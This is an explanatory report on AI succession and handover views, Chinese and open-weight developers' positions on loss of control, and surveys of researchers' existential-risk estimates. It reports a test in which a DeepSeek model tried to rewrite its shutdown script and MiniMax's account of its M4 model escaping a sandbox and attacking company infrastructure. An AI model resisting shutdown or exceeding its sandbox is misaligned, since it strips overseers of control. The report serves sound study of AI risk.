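Some writers call a stronger view successionism. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, reports that Sigal Samuel of Vox defined its supporters as people who think AI is humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand over the world even if people went extinct. Torres objects that the label hides a larger group, who reject succession by separate machines but want transformed versions of themselves to replace ordinary humans. Sutton's argument allows for either outcome.

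The best-known remarks of this kind are attributed to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Max Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page argued with Elon Musk at a party, called digital life a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of favouring his own species. Musk has told much the same story. But Musk has competed with Google in AI for years and Tegmark campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so neither is a neutral witness. Their accounts of one old argument also do not show what Page thinks now.

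Musk's position is unclear. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying that if superintelligence travelled beyond the solar system, it would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Teslo thinks Musk has accepted the idea, although in September Musk also backed calls for slower development.

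Dan Faggella argues that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, according to Shapiro (2026) in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. Shapiro once agreed but no longer does. He says a growing but "still small" chorus sees humanity as a stepping stone.

### Handing over while people survive

A milder idea, which its critics call handoverism, has more support. People would survive, perhaps very comfortably, but would entrust the direction of their future to a benevolent AI. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended one version, writing that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that its alignment was complete, he would prefer to let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". The argument is that a wiser and kinder decision-maker would do better than people who kept overruling it.

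Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent. Alexander's condition assumes that someone has already answered the first question. The second is harder for him, because people who handed over control and later regretted it could not vote to take it back.

Many people in the industry seem to accept a handover to AI without liking it. Dean Ball, who now leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this a "silent consensus" that exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He urged his audience to reject it and developed the argument, as his personal view, in his 18 November essay *The Silent Consensus*. Four days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be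 okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He blamed "lazy thinking" for the belief that superintelligence is inevitable (Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026).

On 25 November Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought advanced AI could eventually take over decisions that humans make now. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report.

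Some critics doubted Amodei's denial that he supports handover. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) cited an old Anthropic slide, which came out in litigation, describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argued that it was reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's essays and from what other Anthropic leaders had said. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. Mowshowitz's reading seems safer, because an old slide is poor evidence of what a chief executive believes today.

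Mowshowitz's more serious complaint also applies to OpenAI. He thinks most AI leaders know that people do not want a handover to AI, but have no stable alternative if they build superintelligence. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has suggested using aligned AI systems to monitor the others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz notes that Barak does not know a good way to impose one. Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligence is the only option he knows of that avoids both a handover and anything at least as bad.

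### How many developers hold these views

These examples do not show how common the views are. Surveys find that few AI researchers name existential threat as their main worry, but a researcher can worry more about something else and still think the threat is real. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the companies. The estimate is an informal impression, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay. She thinks outright successionism is uncommon.

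Their influence on AI development varies. LeCun no longer works at Meta, and Wang, who now leads its AI work, has publicly worried about losing control of AI. Jordan, Narayanan and Kapoor have no frontier model to build or withhold. Huang supplies chips to the companies that build these models, and his view matches that of President Trump, who called the idea of an AI takeover "a HOAX". Trump's view matters because Amodei's plan for a joint slowdown needs the government's help.

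Of the people others have linked to succession, Musk has the most direct power because he runs SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Page gave up his executive role at Google's parent company in 2019, but he and his co-founder Sergey Brin kept shares with a majority of the votes.

Sutton has influenced frontier companies mainly through his methods, and a company can use reinforcement learning without sharing his views on succession. In July 2026 he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start his own lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The new company, Oak Lab, wants to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Such a system would be harder to control whatever its makers thought about succession. Even if a developer tested it thoroughly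 before release, it might have learned to behave quite differently six months later.

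## Where Chinese and open-weight developers stand

A promise by OpenAI or Anthropic not to build uncontrollable systems would do little good if companies elsewhere built them anyway. Chinese scientists have warned about loss of control since at least 2023, and some have asked for stricter rules than any American company has accepted. Chinese companies have said much less, although DeepSeek, one of the best known, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that addresses the danger directly. DeepSeek also releases its models as open weights, which anyone can download, and this raises the question of what a developer can still control after release.

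### What Chinese scientists have signed

The main joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Bengio and Russell convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023, together with Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Participants warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) records. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.)

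They wanted governments to draw red lines and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators that their systems would not cross the lines, both during training and before release. Russell said that developers who could not show their approach was safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." This is stricter than OpenAI's 2026 proposal.

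IDAIS's second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Two of its red lines concern loss of control most directly: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should act to increase its own power unduly. Others cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and systems that mislead their designers about what they can do.

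The line on self-improvement still allows AI to do much of the research for its successor, as long as people approve the work and take part in it. A manager who approved a hundred training runs a day without understanding any of them might satisfy the wording, even though that is close to what Amodei fears.

Yao signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and Hinton signed the last two, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page kept by the research group FAR AI. The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, again put the burden of proof on developers. Both men attended a further meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that at a conference there that month, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April, warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control.

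None of the 19 signatories of the Oxford statement listed a current job at a company building frontier models, so the statement is evidence about scientists, not developers. But the scientists may have some influence on developers. In Beijing they presented the red lines to senior officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the officials as enthusiastic. Ya-Qin Zhang later said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements in making policy. He helped found the meetings, so he is not a neutral judge of their importance.

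Chinese scientists do not all agree, either. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, rejected American calls for a slowdown. "Development is paramount," he said (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. This is compatible with the red lines, because someone can oppose a general slowdown and still think that no system should copy itself without permission.

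### What Chinese companies have signed

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the international safety commitments announced at the 2024 Seoul summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautioned that lack of interest was not necessarily why the others did not sign.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance linked to a government research institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the text closely resembled that of the Seoul commitments.

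China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the pledge as an example of "imagined convergence" between China and the West. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a company that promises it might be thinking of runaway AI, but might equally be thinking of data leaks or content that the government forbids. Companies also have good reasons to sign when a body close to their regulator asks them to. The pledge shows that they were willing to adopt the language of frontier safety, but it is weak evidence that their leaders worry about losing control of AI.

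### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's new policy is better evidence because it is specific. It names four main risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to guide a model reliably, modify it or shut it down (刘 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This category includes self-replication and self-improvement, so the policy covers some of the same dangers as the Beijing red lines.

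For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services. The table is based on Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

| Tier | Capability in a given area of risk | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
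| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the risk is unacceptable, and could also switch to a different version or remove the dangerous capability.

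This commitment is conditional, though not on what rivals promise. It covers release but not development. DeepSeek approves online services separately from downloads, so it could keep a model's weights private and still sell access to it. The published accounts contain no commitment by the company not to build a system it cannot control, which is the commitment Altman and Brockman asked of every frontier lab.

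A model's tier also depends on how capable other companies' models are. Suppose the best open-weight model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, the best closed model completes 90%, and DeepSeek's new model completes 70%, which puts it in L2. If another company then releases the weights of a model that completes 75%, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, even though it is as capable as before.

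This makes sense for misuse, because a criminal who can already download the 75% model gains little from the 70% one. The reasoning works less well for loss of control, because a model that tends to resist its operators adds a new danger even if a more capable model is already available. DeepSeek seems aware of the difference, since its policy distinguishes between a model that is able to deceive people and one that is inclined to, but the policy assigns tiers by capability alone.

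The committee will have at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and staff, with outside experts invited when necessary. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, adds that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell why a particular model passed.

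The policy appeared three days after OpenAI's post and Amodei's second essay. The company probably needed more than three days to write a 12-page framework and set up a committee, so the policy is unlikely to have been a reply.

### Replies to the call for a slowdown

In October, Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave the clearest answer from a Chinese company. He said that people in the Chinese market probably feel the risks of AI much less than Americans in the industry do, and that Chinese developers' first task is to catch up. He expects that once they do, they will see the risks as the leading American companies do, according to Kuai Keji's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026).

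Xu disagreed more about timing than about the danger. His position is reasonable if companies can recognise the risks only by working at the frontier, and a company that is behind has less to slow down. But OpenAI's July incident was public, and Huawei did not need to build a similar swarm of agents to learn from it. If every company waits until it reaches the frontier to worry about the risks, more companies will be there by then, and agreement will be harder to reach.

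Chinese officials were more hostile. The foreign ministry saw no reason for a pause, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*. The commerce ministry also attacked Amodei's September essay, which had urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The ministry's hostility is not surprising, since the plan to slow everyone down would also cut off China's supply of these goods. Its reaction is therefore weak evidence of how it would view a slowdown without export controls.

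Chinese state media questioned the American companies' motives. Analysts interviewed for Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) thought the companies wanted to protect their market position, a view similar to David Sacks's. Chinese officials have nevertheless endorsed the principle of human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence, includes a call to ensure "that mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

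As far as is known, the leaders of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba have not replied to the slowdown calls. Their silence is not evidence that they disagree, since nobody had really asked the Chinese companies to join. Amodei's plan left China to governments, and then only "to the extent this is possible" (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). A Chinese executive who endorsed the plan would also have contradicted two ministries.

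### Why releasing a model changes the question

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, add filters, correct faults or switch it off. Once the developer releases the weights, it cannot do any of this to copies that other people hold. DeepSeek acknowledges that releasing weights weakens its control, and that the download does not include the safeguards on its servers.

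In late November Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, published a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, the model did so 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them. Anyone who downloads a model gets it without those filters. Attempts in a test are far from loss of control, but they suggest that results from a company's online service can make the downloadable version look safer than it is.

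Whoever runs a copy of a model can normally switch it off, so a model that its developer cannot recall is not necessarily beyond human control. But control passes from one developer to everyone who has a copy. If a million people download a model and one in 100,000 leaves it running unsupervised, there are ten unsupervised copies that the developer cannot stop. Shutting down every copy, as the Oxford signatories wanted, would be practically impossible.

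Releasing a model's weights also requires the developer to judge abilities the model does not have yet. As o1 showed, further training can make a model far more capable. Other people could do this to a downloaded model years later, using methods that did not exist when its developer tested it. A closed model can also be trained further, but its developer can test it again before anyone else uses it.

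### The case for release

The best argument for open weights is that they spread power more widely. Altman and Brockman want humanity to keep control of its future, but if one company controlled the only superintelligence, most of humanity would have lost that control. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. Open weights also let a hospital or a small country run its own system without depending on a supplier that could raise prices or cut off access.

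The reply is that weights are of limited use without computers to run them. M4, a model from the Chinese start-up MiniMax, has 2.7 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, storing it takes 2.7 terabytes of memory, or about 34 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A university could afford that, but most people could not, and running the model at scale would take far more chips. Release therefore spreads power from a few companies to thousands of organisations, some of which may be criminal. Whether that is safer depends on whether a few powerful companies pose a greater danger than the least careful of thousands of users.

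Supporters also argue that many researchers can find faults that a company's own staff miss. Concordia's test is a good example, because outsiders need the weights to easily run a model without its maker's filters. DeepSeek adds that people defending against cyberattacks can run an open model on their own machines.

This argument works well for ordinary open-source software, where someone finds a fault, the maintainers fix it and users install the new version. Scrutiny also makes future open-weight models safer, but it does little about the copies already in circulation, because people who prefer an unsafe version can keep it.

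The remaining argument, that today's open models are not dangerous enough for any of this to matter, is getting weaker. It was fairly convincing when open models could do little on their own, but MiniMax has reported that M4 broke modern encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks, escaped from a sandbox and attacked the company's own infrastructure (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). This does not prove that M4 could escape human control, but an escaping system would need these abilities.

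Even if the argument is right about every current model, it justifies releasing only those models. It implies that some later model would be too dangerous to release, so a developer that relies on the argument ought to be able to say roughly at what point it would stop releasing them.

### Where developers would stop

DeepSeek has given the fullest answer so far. MiniMax has not described a general rule, but it restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and will provide them separately to a small number of approved Chinese research institutions. The table lists the positions of the main Chinese developers. "None found" means only that no public statement has been found.

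| Developer | On loss of control | On withholding weights | On the calls for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Names it as one of four main risks | Will withhold them if the risk is unacceptable | None found |
| MiniMax | None found | Restricted some capabilities in M4's public release | None found |
| Zhipu | None found beyond its general safety pledges | None found | None found |
| Alibaba | None found beyond the 2024 industry pledge | None found | None found |
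| Moonshot | None found | None found | None found |
| Huawei | Expects to share the American companies' view of the risks later | None found | Catch up first |

Outside China, Zuckerberg has qualified his support for openness. He wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, but he did not specify what it would withhold. The French company Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments, but it is unclear whether it has set its own threshold for keeping a model's weights private.

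In China, the government may end up making this decision. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance open source with security. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source, and some observers concluded that Beijing had accepted the risks. Webster points out that the second of the four views Xi set out was to "ensure security and controllability". Policy analysts quoted in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that rules could change soon because Chinese models were catching up with the frontier. If Xu is right that Chinese companies will take the danger seriously once they catch up, they may reconsider open release at about the same time as their government.

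## How AI researchers rate the risk in surveys

Researchers who estimate the danger from AI disagree widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has estimated a 99% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, while LeCun has put it below 1%, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Company staff have given figures in between. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, sees at least a 10% chance of human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance above 10% within the next decade but considers the risk from present models low, Common Dreams reported. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites higher estimates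 from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (about 50%, with no time frame), and Marcus Williams of OpenAI (reportedly 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown).

These numbers cover different periods and conditions, and come from people who chose to speak in public. Surveys also reach researchers who would never volunteer an opinion, but their results depend heavily on the questions.

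### Tool or agent

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning to find the beliefs behind the disagreement. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference. About 10% (111 people) replied. Of these, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows each group's average rating for the six statements most relevant to loss of control.

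| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
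| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Respondents who thought that future AI would be a tool without goals were also more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that an off-switch would always work. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. Those who held the opposite view, that AI is an "uncontrollable agent", tended to expect advanced systems to try to preserve themselves and to want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. Plenty of respondents probably mixed the two views. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is a fairly low threshold.

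More respondents agreed with the first statement in the table than with any other (78% in the paper's summary, 77% in its results), but it is a weak claim. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Like the 2023 statement on extinction, the first statement does not mention control.

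Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. A system built to cure malaria and one built to win at chess would both fail if somebody turned them off. In the detailed results, 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The other 16% or so must have known a little. The paper's summary mistakenly reports that only 21% had heard of it. More people accepted the prediction than knew the term, since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

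The differences between groups are less reliable than they look in the table, because the groups were probably small. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the group had seven people. Most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. The industry averages are consistent with a group of 14.

### What researchers name first

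*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey led from University College London, found that 3.4% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk. Sceptics of existential risk like this figure best.

The team emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. It reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Researchers answered in June and July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so the results are older than they look from the publication date.

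The team sorted the 3,718 answers to the question about worries into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). No worry was close to dominant, so 3.4% is low but still about a third of the highest figure.

The 3% figure also leaves out most of the people who worried about control. The team counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, and "disempowerment" at 1.0%. The three categories total at most 8.4%, because one answer could fall into more than one of them. That would be more than jobs and slightly less than misinformation, although merging other related categories would raise their totals too. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in the commentary *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell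 the full story". The share was similar in universities and industry.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Some of their results support this, such as the 87% of respondents who thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. But 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. People do not usually expect a normal technology to match them at most intellectual work. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5%, against 1% of those who did not), but also more in favour of developing AI as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reports that about four in ten of all respondents opposed this and 29% supported it.

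### What probability researchers give

The best-known survey was conducted in October 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the views of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that ran the survey, wrote to about 20,000 people and offered them $50 each. About 15% responded.

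Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The basic version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in a similarly lasting and serious way. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A second version added "within the next 100 years" and also had a median of 5%, with a mean of 14.4%.

The remaining version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. These answers should have been lower than those to the basic version, because AI could also ruin humanity without anyone losing control of it, for example if a dictator had perfectly obedient AI. Respondents were assigned questions at random, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine. An effect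 that can double the median is large compared with many of the differences people argue about.

Everyone was also asked about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and the median was again 5%. On each of the four questions, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts disagreed about how to respond to the risk. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

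### How 3% and one half can both be right

The mean in these surveys is about three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance of extinction as follows:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The ten answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3%. If the most worried researcher moved from 80% to 99%, the mean would rise to 18.2% and the median would stay at 5%. A headline writer could truthfully report that researchers see a 5% chance or a 16% chance, but neither figure describes the two who think there is no chance.

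Suppose someone asks the same ten people what worries them most about AI. The researcher at 80% names extinction. The one at 40% names election rigging, because they expect some company to use AI for that long before extinction. Others mention fraud or their children's jobs. Only one in ten names extinction, although six in ten gave it at least a 5% chance. The London survey asked for a top worry and AI Impacts asked for a probability, so their results do not conflict.

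It is still odd to believe in a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about fake videos. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of losing everyone amounts to 400 million expected deaths. A researcher who ranked worries by expected deaths would put extinction ahead of almost everything else. Most people instead tend to worry about things that are near and likely. Some respondents may also not have quite believed their own numbers.

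AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, discusses a 2023 study by another group in which people saw examples of rare events, such as the chance of dying by lightning, before giving estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that someone who meant a tiny chance would more naturally have entered 0% or 1% than 5%. It is also hard to see how the many answers of 10% or 50% could all have come from people who meant a tiny chance. These points are fairly convincing support for the claim that many researchers see a real risk, but they do not make the 5% figure a measurement of that risk.

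A probability is still more useful than a ranking of worries to a developer deciding whether to train a model. A 5% chance of losing control would remain 5% even if the engineers worried more about fraud.

### The objection to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risks carefully,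 and wanted funding for research to assess each risk properly.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for campaigns about existential risk.

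Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject "should definitely have at least one survey". In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts adds that people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to disprove this. It accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that governments have to rely on some guess about the future when they decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

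Dietterich's point about assumptions is good but does not apply to every question. None of the three versions of the extinction question requires respondents to assume that such a machine will exist, so a researcher who thought it impossible could answer 0%. Van Erven's complaint is harder to fix than it sounds, because a more precise question might have produced even more alarming headlines. The version that named a cause, the inability to control AI, got higher answers than the vague one.

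Grace's answer is therefore enough to defend the modest claim that concern is common among researchers. Dietterich's criticism still applies to the stronger claim that the chance of extinction is about 5%. A civil engineer who says that a bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing can show the calculation behind that figure, but these respondents had none.

### The people who did not answer

At least 85% of the researchers invited to each of these surveys did not respond. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, but they make up about 7.5% of those invited. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 7.5%, if all the nonrespondents would have answered below 5%, to about 92.5%, if they would all have answered 5% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires evidence about who replied and why.

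AI Impacts has collected more of this than most organisers do:

- **A vague invitation.** It described the topic as "the future of AI progress", so people who dislike talk of extinction had little reason to stay away.
- **Few dropouts.** Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.
- **The same result without enthusiasts.** Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little also had a median of 5%.

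The last of these is the strongest, because if worried people had been overrepresented in the survey and raised the result, removing the most interested respondents should have lowered it.

Some bias remains because women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so having fewer of them lowered the overall estimate. Dietterich, himself a sceptic, refused to take part because of the questions. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, did not respond because she rarely answers emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspects that the sample therefore includes too many junior people, and she criticised the organisers for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences.

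Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending a Harvard event on existential risk answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event began, their median estimate was around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and more than two years had passed, but much of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

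### Whether sceptics simply have not read the arguments

Field suggests that much scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew the term scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

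Fear of AI could just as easily lead people to learn the technical terms as result from learning them. Someone who already fears AI will read about how it might go wrong, while someone who finds the idea silly will read something else. Not knowing the terms may not be why skeptics doubt the risk, just as few people can explain the technical terms of astrology but they doubt it for other reasons.

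The safety researchers also account for part of the gap. They know the terms from their job, which they probably chose because they were worried. Suppose 20 respondents knew about scalable oversight and three of them trusted the off-switch, which gives the 15%. The seven safety researchers' average rating on that statement was 1.29, too low for any of them to have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 20, three of the other 13 trusted the off-switch, or 23%. That is still well below 41%, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. Field's correlation of 0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated is also weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

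Field's survey included an experiment in which each respondent read a short text, chosen at random. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. If respondents lacked concern because they didn't know the arguments, reading Russell should have increased concern more than reading the news did. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the results were too weak to show that any text had an effect. This is some evidence against Field's explanation, but not much, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and a short extract can't replace months of study.

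In AI Impacts' data, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates that were similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of researchers who had thought little about them. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the scepticism, but the surveys give no good reason to think that it explains most of it.

Academic habits may be another part of the explanation. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, describes how academics learned to prefer solid results to predictions after the "AI winters", when the field had a bad name because researchers had promised too much. According to the essay, academics are still a little more cautious than others, and some agree that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Such researchers would probably give high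 numbers to AI Impacts and talk about misinformation to the London team.

### Whether opinion has moved

A strong majority of the 524 machine learning researchers surveyed in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) wanted the field to prioritize safety research. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists thought it plausible that AI could lead to a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). "Plausible" is a low standard, and some of them may have been thinking of a 1% chance.

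Only AI Impacts has asked nearly the same question for years. The median probability that researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, although ChatGPT had appeared in between. That stability is reassuring about the method, but it also suggests that the estimates do not respond much to what AI can do. The group has since published a 2024 wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

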